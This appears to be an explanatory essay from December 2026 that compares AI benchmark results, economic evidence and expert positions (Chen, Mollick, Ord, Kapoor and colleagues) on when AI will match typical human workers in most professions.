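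Much office work consists of using software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among the tasks the model can do. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This is fast progress, but a human assistant who mishandled a quarter of the customer records would need constant supervision.

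A test called ORGWorld comes closer to a whole job by putting models through a simulated nine-hour workday, in which their duties change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. These percentages match 39 and 31 successes out of 56 simulations. With so few simulations, Fable 5.2's true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 80%, and even at 80% it would fail an average of one day in every five-day working week.

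AI has done far worse on paid freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, from design to data analysis, that clients had bought on freelance platforms. Human raters compare the AI's files with what the freelancer delivered, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By the middle of 2026 the best result was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. The strongest current models have appeared since then.

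| Test | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's staff tasks, November 2026 | Share of an employee's requirements met | 82% |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra's release | Performance at using a computer | 72.6% |
| ORGWorld, December 2026 | Simulated workdays completed | 69.6% |
| MIT study, late 2025 | Tasks done to a minimally sufficient standard | About 65% |
| GDPx, early November 2026 | Performance in fields where AI is most valuable | 12% |
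| Remote Labor Index, mid-2026 | Whole projects a client could accept | Under 5% |

Grading explains some of the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Epoch AI gives credit for each requirement a model meets, but a freelance client accepts or rejects the finished work as a whole. In the earlier calculation, a model that met each of ten requirements 65% of the time met all ten just over 1% of the time. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article, citing the index, commented that 45.6% of the failed projects were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or in unusable files. Freelance projects also include more video, audio and design work than most office jobs.

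Test results can also go out of date within months as newer models come out. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that AI scored under 25% on professional tasks in a University of California, Berkeley study, and 2.6% on the hardest ones. One of the models tested was GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

All these tests take place on a computer, so they leave out a large part of service work. A receptionist has to calm an angry visitor, a teacher has to keep order, and a salesperson has to tell when a customer is losing interest. Language models can discuss these situations fluently, but that is weak evidence that they could handle them in person.

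### Physical work

Driving is the physical job in which AI has come furthest. Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, so the cars probably meet the standard of a typical human where they operate. But they operate in few places, and driverless trucks run on only a few highways.

Robots are further behind in other manual trades, such as surgery and house wiring. Erdil does not expect them to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027. Many people fold laundry without training, and it is a small part of any job.

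The gap between AI's abilities in physical and digital work may also be widening. If the rates METR measured continued for five years, the length of driving task that AI can handle would double three times, while the length of software task it can handle would double about fourteen times.

This matters for the 2062 definition because it requires "most" professions. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of every 100 professions consist almost entirely of computer work. An AI that did all 40 perfectly would still have to do 11 more, outside the office, to reach a majority. Progress in language models alone might therefore never be enough, though better models could help engineers build more capable robots.

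### Why economic statistics change more slowly

AI's effect on the economy is much harder to see than its test scores, partly because people still use it for only a small share of their work. If AI saved a quarter of the time (another invented figure) in the 5.7% of American work hours it assisted in 2025, the saving would be about 1.4% of all hours worked. But AI had already assisted about 4.1% of hours in 2024, so the increase in use during 2025 would raise output per hour by only about 0.4%. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

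Another reason, Hong and colleagues suggest, is that AI's work is often good but not good enough to use unchecked. If an analyst needs an hour to make a chart, and 45 minutes to check and repair the AI's version, using AI saves her 15 minutes. Once she can trust the AI's version, she saves nearly the whole hour. Small improvements in quality may therefore do little for productivity until the work is good enough to trust, when another small improvement raises productivity a lot.

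Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI removed that task from its test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes the test understate progress slightly.

Employment figures can change even later than productivity does. A company whose staff work faster may take on more business, or stop replacing people who leave, long before it dismisses anyone. Fortune notes that companies using AI tend to automate routine tasks and the work they once gave to entry-level staff. Such job losses would appear first among young people looking for work, and would be easy to mistake for an ordinary hiring slowdown.

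### The claim that human-level AI has already arrived

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They based this on how the models behave. Johnson, writing for the university, connects their argument with the Turing test.

A common objection is that behaviour alone can't show whether a machine matches human intelligence. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, and our idea of intelligence comes from observing them. Engineers built language models to predict text, so the same answer from a person and a model may not be evidence of the same ability. This is a problem for claims about intelligence, but it has little bearing on the 2062 date, because a business that needs its accounts done correctly doesn't have to know how the accountant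 thinks.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so it makes little sense to compare AI with one person's mind. The test results give this some support, since much of what the models got wrong at Epoch AI depended on knowing what colleagues would find useful. But a typical employee also has only a share of the collective knowledge, and learned it from other people. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger do not show that AI could not learn it too.

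The evidence from jobs is a stronger reason not to treat Chen's claim as the arrival of HLMI. The reader who commented on Hong and colleagues' article compared two results for GPT-5, the best-known model of late 2025. It scored about 57% on a set of tests covering ten mental abilities, but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. A machine can evidently have considerable general ability and still be unable to do most paid work. Chen and his co-authors may be right about intelligence as they understand it, but Walsh's respondents were forecasting when machines could do most human jobs.

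The comparison also depends on which humans are chosen. Mantell and Stewart report that in the strategy video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the highest, where the best human players win about 85%. Astra would still probably do better than most people who have just bought the game. Someone who compares it with experts will therefore think human-level AI is some way off, while someone who compares it with ordinary people may think it is already here.

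### Whether it is near or more than a decade away

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). By AGI he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Within those limits he still finds gaps, though he says they no longer come from simple errors and have become harder to describe.

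Epoch AI's results fit this description well. The models could write the code and analyse the data but often misjudged what mattered. If AI continued to improve as much as it did between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, it could soon meet Mollick's definition, which would be consistent with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. But two versions of one model are little evidence of a trend, and the remaining requirements are probably the hardest.

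Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on threats to humanity, expects a longer wait. In July 2026 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038, defining it as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. He also said that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months, so he agrees with Kokotajlo that an early date is possible but disagrees about how likely it is.

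Ord's argument about experience is the one most relevant to the 2062 definition. He compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but a poor choice to run Apple. A chief executive needs relationships, knowledge of the company's culture and perhaps a decade of watching how markets change. Ord thinks a highly intelligent AI might need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level.

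Many copies of an AI could shorten this delay by pooling what they learn. A thousand copies that each worked for a year at a different company would collect a thousand years of experience. But all of that experience would come from the same year, so if no recession happened that year, none of the copies would have worked through one. If superintelligence arrived at Ord's median date and the longest delay applied, AI would not reach senior level in the slowest professions until 2058. Most professions do not require senior-level work from a typical employee, so AI would probably meet the 2062 definition much sooner.

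Some of Ord's evidence is now dated. He expected the best models of July to make at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation, but by November Mollick thought simple errors were no longer the main problem. Ord also doubted that AI could decide which mathematical questions are worth asking or create new theories. The proofs of the following autumn don't refute this, because people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis long before AI solved them.

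### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues think the debate about dates puts too much weight on capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. Two of them had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. The newer essay uses the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and because drugs can be dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to look for safe ways to shorten the trials.

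This position is compatible with almost any date for HLMI. A machine could match typical workers in most professions in 2030 and still not replace many of them until 2050, if laws, habits and customers slowed its adoption. The slow spread of self-driving cars is good evidence for this argument, since Kapoor and colleagues say that resistance continues even though the cars are safer.

The evidence from offices is less clear. Hong and colleagues found that AI's work fell short at Epoch AI, and the company began automating its charts once AI could make them. If institutions were the main obstacle, many employers would instead be refusing to hand over tasks that AI already does well. But Epoch AI studies AI and has no unions or regulators to satisfy over a chart, so it probably adopts the technology faster than a hospital or a bank would. Researchers could learn more by measuring how long different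 employers take to hand over tasks that AI has clearly mastered.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) assembles an international panel to review the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists 12 takeaways from the panel's 2026 report. The panel says AI is already transforming software, mathematics and the creative industries, which people had thought were beyond its reach. It also thinks investment in AI is propping up parts of the American economy.

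None of the 12 takeaways gives a date for human-level AI. The panel observes that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today, and expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues. It also says the pace might not continue, because the method behind most recent progress, using ever more computing power and data, is running into shortages of both. Developers have responded by having models use more computation to reason before they answer.

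### How much depends on the definition

Much of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used the same definition. The table applies five standards to the AI of December 2026.

| Standard | Who uses it | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level intelligence, judged by behaviour | Chen and co-authors | Arguably |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks | Mollick | Almost, in his view |
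| Most professions, as well as a typical human | Müller and Bostrom; Walsh | No |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | AI Impacts | No |
| Able to take over the world, and doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress | Ord | No |

Chen, Mollick and Ord could all accept every answer in the last column. Kapoor and colleagues could too, since their main claim is about what happens after AI becomes capable. Summarizing the four positions as "already here", "almost here", "2038" and "it depends on institutions" would make them sound far more opposed than they are.

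Researchers would still disagree about how quickly AI will learn the parts of a job that cannot be checked automatically. Kokotajlo expects automated AI researchers to overcome such weaknesses within a few years at most. Ord thinks some experience can only be gained over calendar time, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that success on checkable tasks is strong evidence of ability on the rest. This disagreement matters less for Walsh's definition than for a superhuman AI researcher, because a typical worker's judgement is a lower standard. But Walsh's definition also covers cooks and electricians, and present evidence suggests that robots will take longer to match them than language models will take to match office staff.
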